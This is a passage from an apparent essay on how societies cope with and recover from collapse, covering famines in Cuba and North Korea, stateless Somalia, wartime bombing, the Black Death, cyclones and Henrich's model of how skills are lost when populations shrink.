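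*Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden* (Franco, Bilal and colleagues, 2013) used surveys in the city of Cienfuegos to measure the effect on people's weight. Between 1991 and 1995, adults lost an average of 5.5 kilograms, and thin people lost weight as well as fat ones.

This loss is surprisingly small for a large cut in food. The physiologist Kevin Hall and colleagues estimated in 2011 that an adult who permanently eats 24 kilocalories less a day will end up about one kilogram lighter, with most of the loss in the first three years. At that rate, a permanent cut of 1,036 kilocalories a day would lead to a loss of around 43 kilograms. The worst shortage did not last long enough to cause the full loss, but Cubans were also walking and cycling more, which should have made them lose more weight. They must have been eating considerably more than the official figures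 show, probably because they wasted less and got food from gardens and the black market.

Some effects on health were good. An earlier study, *Impact of energy intake, physical activity, and population-wide weight loss* (2007), found that deaths from diabetes fell by 51 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 35 per cent between 1997 and 2002. Franco and colleagues found that the share of Cubans with diabetes more than doubled after people regained the weight.

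The crisis may not explain all of this improvement. Deaths fell fastest after 1996, when people were already eating more, although heart disease and diabetes take years to develop, so any benefit could have been delayed. Cubans also smoked less, with cigarette sales per adult falling by more than a third between 1990 and 1997. During the crisis itself, death rates among older people rose modestly. Franco and colleagues emphasise that the decline was slow and that people kept going to work and school. The health service continued to visit households, and the government gave extra rations to children, older people and pregnant women.

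Cuba went on importing wheat, rice and cooking oil throughout the crisis, although enthusiasts for small farms often present it as a country that learned to feed itself. The gardens supplied a large share of the vegetables eaten in cities, but vegetables contain few calories, and Cuba grows almost no wheat. In 2007 an official said that imports made up 84 per cent of the basic food basket. The agronomists Miguel Altieri and Fernando Funes-Monzote objected that this figure covered only rationed food, and that the country's overall dependence was lower and had been falling. On either account, Cubans in the Special Period had fewer imports but still had some, so their experience gives little idea of how they would have lived without any.

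### Famine in North Korea

By 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their earlier level. Its farms were unusually dependent on industry. With little flat land and a short growing season, the country had relied on heavy doses of fertiliser and on thousands of electric pumps to irrigate its rice fields. Fertiliser factories needed coal and electricity, power stations needed coal, and coal mines needed electricity to run their pumps and trains. As oil and spare parts ran out, each shortage made the others worse.

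By the mid-1990s, electricity production had fallen by perhaps 40 per cent and farmers had a fifth or less of the fertiliser they had used in the late 1980s. Floods in 1995 and 1996 ruined crops and filled mines with water. The grain harvest roughly halved. Most city people depended on state rations, which stopped almost entirely in the industrial north-east.

Nobody knows how many people died. The demographers Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek used the censuses of 1993 and 2008 to estimate between 240,000 and 420,000 deaths from 1993 to 2000. Other demographic estimates range up to about a million. The South Korean charity Good Friends estimated 3.5 million, about a sixth of the population, by extrapolating from interviews with refugees in China. This is almost certainly too high, because many of the refugees came from the worst-hit provinces. The lower estimates are more believable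 because the censuses cover the whole country, although they come from a secretive government.

People often survived by breaking rules. They gathered wild plants, planted maize on steep hillsides, and sold furniture, scrap metal and homemade noodles in informal markets. Officials alternately tolerated and suppressed these markets, which by the end of the decade supplied much of city households' food. Many of the traders were women, because the state kept a closer watch on men's attendance at work, even in factories that had stopped producing. Within a few years, factory workers and clerks had become traders, which suited them better than farming because they had no land.

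### Why the outcomes differed

North Korea did not cope better than Russia and Cuba, although it should have if lost farming skills were the main danger. About three quarters of Russians and Cubans lived in towns and cities in 1990, compared with about 60 per cent of North Koreans. Having more farmers did not help much when the farms needed pumps and factory fertiliser. This supports Kemp's claim that a society can lose its fallback even if its people still have the skills, and it suggests that counting farmers can badly overstate how many people could feed themselves.

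North Korean farmers could not always keep what they grew. In 1995 the government cut the amount of grain that farm families could keep from 167 to 107 kilograms per person a year. This provided only about 1,000 kilocalories a day, so many farmers hid grain or harvested early. Private plots were only around 100 square metres. A typical Russian dacha garden was six times as large, and its owner could sell the potatoes grown there.

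The Cuban government gave everyone a basic ration and protected the groups most likely to fall ill, while North Korea's rationing system favoured the capital, the army and people the government considered loyal. Under pressure from a riot in Havana in August 1994 and the departure of some 35,000 people on rafts, the Cuban government also reopened the private farmers' markets it had closed in 1986. North Koreans needed permits to travel between counties, so hungry people could not easily go where there was food.

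Both countries could still buy food abroad. North Korea asked for international help in 1995, and food aid eventually reached about a third of its people. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland argue that the government responded to the aid by buying less food itself, and that it could have covered the shortfall by spending modestly more on imports. If they are right, the famine was due more to political choices than to a lack of fertiliser, which fits what Ó Gráda found for the worst famines of the twentieth century.

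Three countries are too few to separate these causes. Cuba's tropical climate lets it grow vegetables all year, and Russia had no floods on the scale of North Korea's in 1995. But Cuba and North Korea were both dictatorships, and the same shock led to mild hunger in Cuba and mass starvation in North Korea. How a government distributes food and whether it lets people trade therefore probably mattered more than how specialised its economy was.

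### Somalia without a government

Somalia lost its central government in January 1991, when rebels drove out the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre. Kemp calls the collapse a blessing for Somali citizens. He reports that a decade later maternal deaths had fallen by 30 per cent, infant mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. School enrolment and literacy also fell, which he blames mainly on donors who withdrew their aid for education.

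These figures closely match those in *Better off stateless* (Leeson, 2007), which compared 18 measures of welfare in the last years of Barre's rule, 1985 to 1990, with the same measures in 2000 to 2005. Nearly all improved. Infant deaths, for example, fell from 152 to 115 per thousand births, and the share of people living on less than a dollar a day fell from 60 to 43 per cent. The economist Peter Leeson argued that a government which preys on its people can be worse than none. Barre's government had seized land, censored the press and bombed its own cities.

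The comparison leaves out the years from 1991 to 1999. War and drought caused a famine in 1991 and 1992 that killed more than 200,000 people, out of a population of perhaps seven million, and an average for 2000 to 2005 doesn't include those deaths. The evidence of taller skeletons after the fall of Rome has the same weakness.

The baseline is also unusually bad, because civil war had reached the north by 1988, when Barre's air force destroyed most of Hargeisa, the country's second city. Statelessness would probably look less attractive compared with the early 1980s, or with what a better government might have achieved, though Leeson could reply that the war was part of what Barre's government did to Somalis. Somaliland, the region around Hargeisa, set up its own government in the 1990s and has been more peaceful than the rest of the country.

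The data are poor. Somalia published no full census after 1975, and many of its health statistics are estimates based partly on data from other countries. In *Somalia after state collapse*, Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh broadly agree with Leeson and find that Somalia improved relative to other African countries, but they say that all the data should be treated with "extreme caution".

Kemp adds that Somalia improved on most measures even relative to Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia. This is a fairer test than looking at Somalia alone, because vaccines and mobile phones were spreading everywhere. But the neighbours had their own problems. AIDS greatly reduced life expectancy in Kenya during the 1990s, and Ethiopia fought a war with Eritrea from 1998 to 2000.

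Somalis also had a great deal of outside help. UN agencies vaccinated children and supplied food. By the early 2000s, relatives abroad were sending home several hundred million dollars a year, and traders used the money to import rice, medicine and telephone equipment. Clan elders and religious courts settled disputes, so people still had some authority to turn to. Much of the economy kept running after the state collapsed because it could still trade with countries that were functioning normally.

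That protection did not prevent another famine in 2011, which was caused by drought and high food prices and killed about 258,000 people in southern and central Somalia. By then an internationally backed government held parts of the capital, while the Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled most of the famine area and kept out many aid agencies.

Generalist skills did not save the people who suffered most in Somalia in 1992. Many were farming families who grew sorghum and kept animals around Baidoa, one of the country's most fertile areas. Rival militias fought over the area, emptied the underground pits where farmers stored their grain, and took their livestock. Nomadic herders, who could move their animals away from the fighting, generally fared better.

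## How quickly do societies recover from destruction and mass death?

In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill tried to explain why countries recover so quickly after an invasion. An enemy can burn a country and carry off nearly everything movable, yet a few years later there may be little sign of the damage. Mill argued that people constantly use up and replace most of what they own. They would have eaten the stolen grain within a year anyway and worn out the burnt clothes soon afterwards, so the survivors mainly have to do their usual work with less to live on in the meantime. They still have their land, their sturdier buildings and their skills. Mill added that recovery is fast only if the enemy has not wiped out the working population and the survivors do not starve first.

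Economists often describe a country's output with this equation:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is the number of workers, and A stands for technology and organisation. The exponent α is usually about a third. By this equation, output falls by 21 per cent if a war destroys half the capital, and by 37 per cent if it kills half the workers instead. Losing half the capital would also give people a strong reason to rebuild, because more workers would share each machine and a new machine would add 59 per cent more output than before the war.

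The equation assumes that all workers are interchangeable and keep working together as before. Both assumptions are doubtful in a specialised economy.

### When exchange breaks down

The American economist Jack Hirshleifer compared Mill's explanation with the historical record in *Disaster and Recovery*, a 1963 survey for the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military. In a later summary for the economics website Econlib, he distinguished disasters that strike one community from those that strike a whole society.

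In 1943, Allied fire raids destroyed about half of Hamburg's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3 per cent of those at risk. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate again within days, although water remained a problem. The central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had regained 80 per cent of its former productivity. The disaster struck one community, and other parts of Germany could still house and feed the roughly half a million people who moved there permanently.

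Between 1917 and 1921, Russia's industrial production fell to a fifth of its pre-war level, and Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) lost more than half their inhabitants in three years. The Bolshevik government tried to do without markets and even money. It seized grain from peasants, who then had little reason to grow more than they needed. Hirshleifer points out that the economy sank further after the Bolsheviks won the civil war, and began to recover almost as soon as they allowed trade again in 1921.

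He may blame this policy too much, since Russia had been at war for most of seven years and had a severe drought in 1921. But it is revealing that people left the factories for the villages. Most Russians were still peasants, and many city workers had relatives with land.

After 1945, West Germany had workers and machines but could not make full use of them. The historian Werner Abelshauser estimated that its industry had about a fifth more capital at the end of the war than in 1936, because wartime investment had outweighed the bombing. Yet industrial production in 1947 was only about two fifths of the 1936 level. Money was nearly worthless and the authorities held food prices down, so farmers held back their crops and city people travelled to the countryside to barter. Broken railways and a shortage of coal made things worse. In June 1948 officials introduced a new currency and lifted many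 price controls. Industrial output rose by about half in six months, though historians disagree about how much of this growth the reforms caused, because output was already rising.

### Bombed cities in Japan

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, measured recovery in 303 Japanese cities. American bombers attacked 66 cities during the Second World War, destroyed almost half of the buildings in them and killed about 300,000 people. Around four fifths of the cities in the study escaped almost untouched, so Davis and Weinstein could compare them with the ones that burned. In simplified form, their equation is:

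growth after the war = a + b × growth during the war

Growth means the change in a city's population. b would be 0 if the losses from bombing were permanent and −1 if cities fully recovered from them. Cities can also grow or shrink in wartime for reasons other than bombing, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of wartime growth predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings.

After they allowed for each city's prewar growth rate, b was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. A city that had fallen 20 per cent behind because of the bombing had therefore regained about 15 of those 20 points by 1960 and all of them by 1965. Government spending on reconstruction made little difference, partly because rural areas with little bomb damage received a large share of it.

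Most of the people missing from these cities in 1947 had fled, and the average city with casualties had lost only about 1 per cent of its residents to the bombs. Many of those who fled later returned, bringing their old skills with them. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are better tests of recovery from mass death, because the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21 per cent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's. Both cities returned to their pre-war growth paths, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most.

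Hiroshima's ruined centre was the main hub of business again within five years, according to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, and the site's natural advantages do not explain its recovery. People may have rebuilt there because they expected everyone else to.

Newcomers from the rest of Japan could replace Hiroshima's dead bakers and electricians. If every Japanese city had lost a fifth of its people, far fewer newcomers would have been available. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's position relative to the others, so they could not have detected a loss that all the cities shared.

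### Vietnam and Laos

A poor country might recover more slowly than Japan because of a poverty trap, in which people have so little left after feeding themselves that they cannot replace what they have lost. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) looked for such traps in 584 districts. About 70 per cent of the American bombs, missiles and rockets fell on a tenth of the districts. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

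Quang Tri lay beside the 17th parallel, which diplomats chose in 1954 as the border between North and South Vietnam. They could as easily have chosen a line a degree further north or south, so a district's distance from the border had little to do with the district's economic prospects. Miguel and Roland used this distance to separate the effect of the bombing from the effects of other differences between districts.

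By 2002 Vietnam's heavily bombed districts were no poorer than the others, and had similar literacy, electricity supply and population density. People there still consumed somewhat less in the early 1990s, so catching up took about two decades or more after the war. Extra state investment in the early 1980s probably helped. Comparing districts misses any loss that the whole country shared. In 2005 income per head was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, though Vietnam's years of central planning may explain much of the gap.

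In neighbouring Laos, the damage has lasted. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) links the bombing to slower growth and a slower shift out of farming in one of the world's poorest countries. American aircraft dropped around 270 million small cluster bombs there, and perhaps 80 million failed to explode, so digging a field can still be deadly. Mill's explanation depends on the destruction ending when the enemy leaves. But Vietnam also has unexploded bombs, so they may be only part of the reason Laos did worse.

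### Laboratories and scientists

In most of the bombed cities, the great majority of skilled people survived. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the harm done by losing such people with the harm done by losing buildings in the science departments of German and Austrian universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect scholars, including roughly 15 per cent of physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Mathematics at Göttingen lost more than half its staff, while many other departments lost nobody. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed some science buildings and missed others. Waldinger followed the departments' research until 1980.

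| | Short-run fall in research output | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Losing 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Still present in 1980, nearly 50 years later |
| Losing 10% of facilities | 0.05 standard deviations | Gone by 1961, less than 20 years later |

Losing people therefore did about four times as much damage at first, and the damage lasted far longer. Losing leading scientists was especially harmful, probably because good researchers attract others.

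The comparison between departments that lost scientists and departments that were bombed is the closest measured test of whether a specialised organisation suffers more from losing its specialists or its equipment. Losing specialists clearly did more harm. But the comparison somewhat understates the importance of equipment, because governments paid for new laboratories, and builders and instrument makers elsewhere could supply them. If those trades had disappeared as well, the missing buildings might have mattered for much longer. Many of the dismissed scientists also went on working in Britain and America, so their knowledge was lost only to their old departments.

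Ganguli and Waldinger (2023, *War and Science in Ukraine*) think the loss of scientists, more than damage to buildings, explains most of the fall in Ukrainian research since Russia's invasion.

Some equipment is nearly as hard to replace as a person. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. It matched each affected laboratory head with a similar scientist elsewhere, 488 people in all. The affected scientists published 16 per cent fewer papers on average and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later.

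The lasting harm came from losing things the scientists had made themselves. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. The same distinction probably applies outside science. A factory can reorder a standard lathe, but it may need years to remake moulds that its own engineers refined over decades.

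### The Black Death

Unlike a bombing raid, the Black Death left buildings and tools intact, but it killed about 40 per cent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. In *Pandemics and Cities*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) estimated its effects on 165 cities, which had about 60 per cent of western Europe's urban population in 1300.

Death rates from the plague varied from about 5 to 80 per cent, largely by chance. It happened to enter western Europe at Messina in Sicily, and it was deadlier in the places it reached early. Milan lost about 15 per cent of its people and Venice about 60. Neither a city's size nor its access to trade predicted its death rate, so it is fairly safe to treat later differences in the cities' growth as effects of the plague.

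For each additional 10 percentage points of its population that a city lost to plague, its growth between 1300 and 1400 was 8.7 points lower. With no recovery, the figure would have been 10, so cities had made up very little of the loss by 1400. The gap had shrunk to 2.8 points by 1500 and disappeared by 1600. Bombed Japanese cities regained their relative positions in less than 20 years. But this comparison exaggerates how much harder it is to replace people than buildings, because plague kept returning for centuries and medieval populations grew slowly even in good times.

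Cities recovered largely by attracting migrants. Good farmland nearby, a river or coast, and old roads and trade routes made a half-empty city worth moving to. In England, deserted villages were more common where fewer people had died, because survivors left poor land to take better-paid work in places with more deaths.

Some cities without such advantages never regained their position. Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 people before the plague but 3,000 in 1377, and it did not recover. The crown had also moved the official wool trade to Calais in 1363, which removed one reason to settle in Winchester. New towns were less likely to appear in the worst-hit regions for the first few decades, but this effect had also disappeared by 1600.

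The plague's death rates are uncertain. The New York Times (2022) reported on a study of ancient pollen, which shows how much land people were farming. The study found signs of catastrophic change in only seven of 21 regions, and farmland expanded in Ireland, central Spain and Lithuania. If the plague killed fewer people in some areas than historians have thought, those areas also had less to recover from.

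### Wages and skilled trades

At first the plague made many workers poorer. Crops rotted in the fields, building stopped, and real wages in England fell by about 20 per cent in two years, according to the survey *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*. Then labour became scarce and wages rose. In Florence, real wages rose immediately, by 87 per cent for unskilled workers but only 27 per cent for skilled ones between 1348 and 1350. A mason who had earned twice as much as a labourer before the plague would now have earned about 1.4 times as much.

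The plague probably did not destroy craft skills more thoroughly than ordinary labour, because skilled wages would then have risen faster than labourers' wages. The economic historian Jan Luiten van Zanden found that skilled workers across western Europe went from earning roughly 100 per cent more than labourers to roughly 50 per cent more, and the gap stayed small. The plague killed masons and labourers at similar rates, so enough masons survived to train the next generation. Borrowing also became cheaper, which would have made years of training easier to afford.

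Common trades like masonry were fairly safe, but rare ones were more likely to die out. If each craftsman has a 40 per cent chance of dying, independently of the others, the chance that all n of them die is 0.4ⁿ. That is effectively zero for 50 masons, about 1 per cent for five bell-founders and 40 per cent for a single bell-founder. An economy that relied on 1,000 specialities, with only five experts in each, could expect to lose about ten specialities completely. The loss could be much greater if the experts in a speciality all worked in the same building.

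The survivors of the Black Death eventually became richer in many places, mainly because each of them had more land. The survey uses a formula by the economists David Weil and Joshua Wilde to estimate this benefit. If income per head equals 1 before the deaths, then afterwards it is:

income per head = [(1 − φ) + φ × (1/s)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here s is the share of people who survive, φ is the share of income that comes from land and other natural resources, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between those resources and everything else. Suppose 60 per cent survive and σ is 2. If φ is 75 per cent, income per head rises by 48 per cent. If φ is 30 per cent, as in poor countries today, it rises by 18 per cent. In a rich country where φ was 5 per cent, it would rise by 3 per cent. Survivors of a modern mass death would therefore gain much less than medieval peasants did.

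The formula also assumes that the survivors can produce everything as efficiently as before. That may be wrong because, as Adam Smith argued, a smaller market supports fewer specialists. This may be why average income in England rose less than wages did. In Spain, both average income and real wages fell for the rest of the century, although a smaller share of people had died there than in many other regions. Spain was thinly populated and had plenty of land even before the plague, which disrupted its farms and markets.

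### Do earlier setbacks help?

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Philip Riris and colleagues looked for patterns in how prehistoric populations recovered from downturns over 30,000 years. They estimated population changes using radiocarbon dates from sixteen regions around the world. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bones and other material that archaeologists can date, so a fall in the number of dates suggests a fall in population. For each downturn, the researchers measured how far the number of dates dropped and how well it recovered.

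Populations that had gone through more frequent downturns tended to withstand later ones better and recover from them faster. Farmers and herders suffered downturns more often than other groups but recovered better overall. Learning could explain this pattern if famine survivors built food stores or made alliances that their descendants maintained.

The evidence for learning is indirect, however. The number of dates also depends on where archaeologists have dug and what the soil has preserved, and a downturn that lasted a few years would not show up. A population also has to recover from one downturn before it can go through another, so groups with many downturns would look resilient even if nobody had learned anything.

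### Cyclones

The economists Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina found much less recovery in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2014). They reconstructed the winds of about 6,700 tropical cyclones from 1950 to 2008 and calculated each country's exposure to them. They compared each country's growth after years of high exposure with its growth after calmer years, controlling for worldwide changes and the country's own trend.

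Incomes had not returned to their earlier path even 20 years after a cyclone. A cyclone stronger than 90 per cent of those in the data left income per head 7.4 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, cancelling almost four years of ordinary growth. The loss built up over about 15 years, at roughly half a percentage point a year, so people would probably not notice it while buildings were being repaired. Rich and poor countries both suffered, but the losses were larger in countries with less experience of cyclones, which fits the idea that earlier setbacks help societies cope with later ones.

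This result is hard to reconcile with Mill's account, since cyclones mostly destroy property and leave skilled people alive. One possible explanation is that rebuilding uses money that would otherwise have paid for new factories and schools. Davis and Weinstein would have missed such a loss if it had slowed growth in every Japanese city, but Hsiang and Jina could detect it because they compared each country with its own past.

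Other economists doubt that disasters usually do such lasting harm. Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues (2013), in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*, found a lasting effect only after the very largest disasters, and it disappeared when they excluded countries that had a political revolution soon afterwards. They studied far fewer events than Hsiang and Jina, so they could easily have missed a small, slow loss.

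### Missing cases

Suppose a disaster strikes 100 towns, 70 recover within 20 years and the other 30 disappear. A historian who studies only the towns that still exist will conclude that towns always recover. The studies of Japan and the Black Death avoid this mistake for cities, because their samples are based on which cities existed, or how large they were, before the disaster, and include those that declined. This was possible only because Japan and western Europe survived and kept records. A society so badly destroyed that it could no longer take a census would be much less likely to appear in such a study.

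Most of the societies in these studies could also rely on a functioning outside world. Japan received about $2 billion of American aid after the war, much of it food, and could buy oil and cotton abroad. Vietnam got fuel and fertiliser from the Soviet Union. An island that loses its power lines to a cyclone can order new ones from a factory outside the storm's path. The measured speed of recovery therefore partly reflects the work of specialists elsewhere, and recovery without outside help could be much slower.

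The Black Death comes closer to a disaster without outside help, because it struck almost all of Europe within a few years. Europe took until about 1600 to recover. But about nine in ten Europeans lived outside towns, and those who survived still had their fields, animals and ploughs.

Native Americans suffered an even greater loss. Jedwab and colleagues cite an estimate that diseases from Europe killed between 75 and 90 per cent of them over about a century. Many societies never recovered, and archaeologists know some of them only from their ruins. Because the survivors also faced conquest, forced labour and the seizure of their land, it is impossible to say how well they would have recovered from disease alone.

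In *Economic Recovery* (1965), Hirshleifer concluded that history gave no reason to be pessimistic about eventual recovery from a nuclear war, although he expected a period of hardship first. He had been more cautious a decade earlier in *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster*, where he warned that social and political breakdown might matter more than the physical damage, since people could leave surviving resources unused or misuse them. He noted that Hamburg, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been supported by the rest of their countries, but seriously doubted that such support would be possible after an attack with a hundred thermonuclear bombs.

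## Can lost skills be relearned?

Most of the bombed cities recovered quickly because their skilled people survived or others moved in. When nobody within reach has a skill, people have to learn it from books, old tools or their own mistakes. Stranded explorers have often had to try this.

### Lost explorers

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from England with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, a sea route around the top of North America. The ships carried a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped them near King William Island, in what is now Arctic Canada, and the crew eventually set out on foot. All 129 men died. Hunger and scurvy killed many, and lead from their tinned food may have weakened them.

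The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how Inuit in this region caught seals in winter. The hunter found a breathing hole under the snow, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt its shape with a curved piece of antler. He covered most of the hole again and placed some down feathers over the gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the feathers moved. The women who sewed his boots made the seams waterproof by using needles finer than the thread. According to *The cultural evolution of technology*, a manual of Inuit technology would run to hundreds of pages.

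The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and he went on to complete the passage. The comparison is a little unfair to Franklin's crew, because Amundsen had only six companions, while 105 of Franklin's men were still alive when they left the ships. Even expert hunters might have struggled to feed that many people in one place. But the crew had about two years to learn from the Netsilik while they still had food, and did not learn enough to live off the land.

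Burke and Wills came closer to copying the local people, but they missed a step in preparing their food whose purpose they could not see. They died in Australia while living on nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* explains that the Yandruwandha prepared the plant carefully to remove the enzyme, whereas the explorers ate it raw. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says instead that the men copied the local nardoo cakes but did not know that they had to soak the seed.

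Wills wrote in his journal that he had a good appetite and enjoyed the nardoo, but that it did not seem to nourish him. Trial and error works badly when wrongly prepared food tastes fine and takes weeks to cause harm. Burke also made learning harder by rudely refusing the Yandruwandha's gifts of food.

These stories probably overstate the difficulty for people who stay in their own country, since they would at least know the seasons and common crops. They would also be more likely to share a language with the nearest farmer.

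### What instructions leave out

Even scientists, who write instructions as part of their work, have trouble learning from them. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The business blog Commoncog quotes him as saying that scientists who used only published papers failed, and that those who succeeded had spent time with somebody who had already built a working laser.

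One reason is that experts do not always know which details matter. Some of the builders happened to arrange their parts so that one wire was short. They saw no reason to mention it, but a laser with a longer wire would not work. In another case, Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire crystals. The Russians hung each crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe. The physicists succeeded only after a group from Glasgow visited Moscow and one of the Russians visited Glasgow.

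Whole institutions can lose knowledge in the same way. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of weapons laboratories and the recollections of people who had worked in them. They concluded that the laboratories would lose some of their knowledge if the work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, and that starting again would then partly require reinvention.

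NASA kept the drawings for the engines of its Saturn V moon rocket, but welders and machinists in the 1960s had adjusted each engine by hand without recording everything they did. In the early 2010s, a team of young engineers took an old engine apart to find out how their predecessors had built it.

### A model of skill loss

Even when teachers survive, pupils may learn less than their teachers knew. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a mathematical model of how this could make a skill decline over many generations.

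In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Copying is hard, so the typical learner ends up less skilled than the teacher by an amount *a*, while *b* measures how widely learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that these results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, so a few learners do far better than the rest and may surpass the teacher.

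Two properties of this distribution lead to the main result. The average learner is better than the typical one by 0.577 × b, so the new generation's average is the teacher's skill minus a, plus 0.577 × b. And the best of N people is, on average, better than the group's average by b × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The teacher was the best of the previous generation, so:

change in average skill per generation = −a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

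The first term lowers skill because copying is imperfect, and the second raises it. The second term grows with N because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally good or lucky.

Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, gives the example of an archery school. The grandmaster scores 150 on a test and the typical student learns to score 30, so a, the gap between them, is 120. The value of b, which measures how much students' scores vary, is 20. In a class of 1,000, the best student should score about 180 and can take over as a better grandmaster. In a class of 10, the best student should score only about 88. If that student teaches the next ten, the best of them will score about 25, and by the third class even the best student will miss the target.

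Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners needed to keep a skill stable:

N = exp(a/b − 0.577)

| a/b (how hard the skill is to copy) | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | about 1,700 |
| 9 | about 4,500 |
| 10 | about 12,400 |

Each time a/b rises by 1, the skill needs about 2.7 times as many learners. A shrinking population could therefore lose the hardest skills while keeping easier ones.

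### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich used the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools when Europeans arrived. People had walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, but rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At European contact, it had about 4,000 inhabitants. Henrich estimated that each skill had about 800 learners, because men and women did different work and he left out children and older people.

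According to the equation, 800 learners can maintain any skill with an a/b of up to about 7.3. If Tasmanians had once belonged to a network of 4,000 learners that included mainlanders, they could have maintained skills with an a/b of up to about 8.9. Skills between 7.3 and 8.9 would have started to decline once the sea cut Tasmania off from the mainland.

Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tools. Mainlanders had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape, on Tasmania's north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period, which fits the prediction that easier skills can keep improving.

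A cold climate does not seem to explain the difference. People in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder than Tasmania, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that learners could not all find and copy the best person on the island, and that the values of a/b were unrealistically high. Henrich replied that if learners were worse at finding the best teacher, skills would decline even at lower values of a/b. Read also thought that climate and the demands of practice could explain the simple tools. Henrich therefore scored the most complex food-getting tools of several peoples by counting their parts. Tasmania scored 7, compared with the 27.4 predicted from its climate. The Tiwi, who lived on isolated islands off northern Australia, scored 6 instead of the predicted 14.6. The people of Groote Eylandt,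 who had the same climate as the Tiwi but kept in contact with the mainland, scored close to the prediction.

That comparison is telling, though it involves only a few islands. However, Read argued in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that models of this kind contradict the data on hunter-gatherers.

The archaeological evidence for a loss is weaker than Henrich's list suggests. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues note that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. The other missing tools may never have reached the island. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to make.

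Vaesen and colleagues also doubt the assumptions about learning. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learn from nobody else, population size makes no difference. People can make up for a less gifted teacher by practising more. Of the eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, only two found that larger populations had more complex tools.

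Henrich and eight co-authors defended the model in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They argued that people usually learn from their parents first, then copy someone better if they see one. In the original equations, this slows the change in skill but does not alter the number of learners needed. They also objected that the negative studies had counted the people in each group, when the number who exchange ideas is what matters. Laboratory experiments support their side. Maxime Derex and colleagues had players learn to design an arrowhead and a fishing net on a computer, and larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated design.

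Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so they did not answer the argument about bone points. The mechanism seems sound, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it. Whatever the Tasmanians lost, they lived on their island for another ten thousand years, so a population can survive without complicated tools.

### Does specialisation help a skill survive?

Vaesen and colleagues also note that when a society divides up its work, fewer people learn each craft, which should make the craft more fragile. But each specialist has much more time to practise, so more difficult crafts become possible.

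In Henrich's terms, specialists keep *a* low through long training, good tools and written records. A trade with 50 apprentices at a time can survive as long as *a/b* is below about 4.5. If a collapse deprives the trade of workshops, measuring instruments and time to practise, *a/b* might rise from 4 to 6, and the number of apprentices needed would rise from 31 to 227. But the trade would probably have fewer apprentices than before, since most people would be busy growing food. Potters in Roman Britain seem to have lost their customers and then their craft in much this way.

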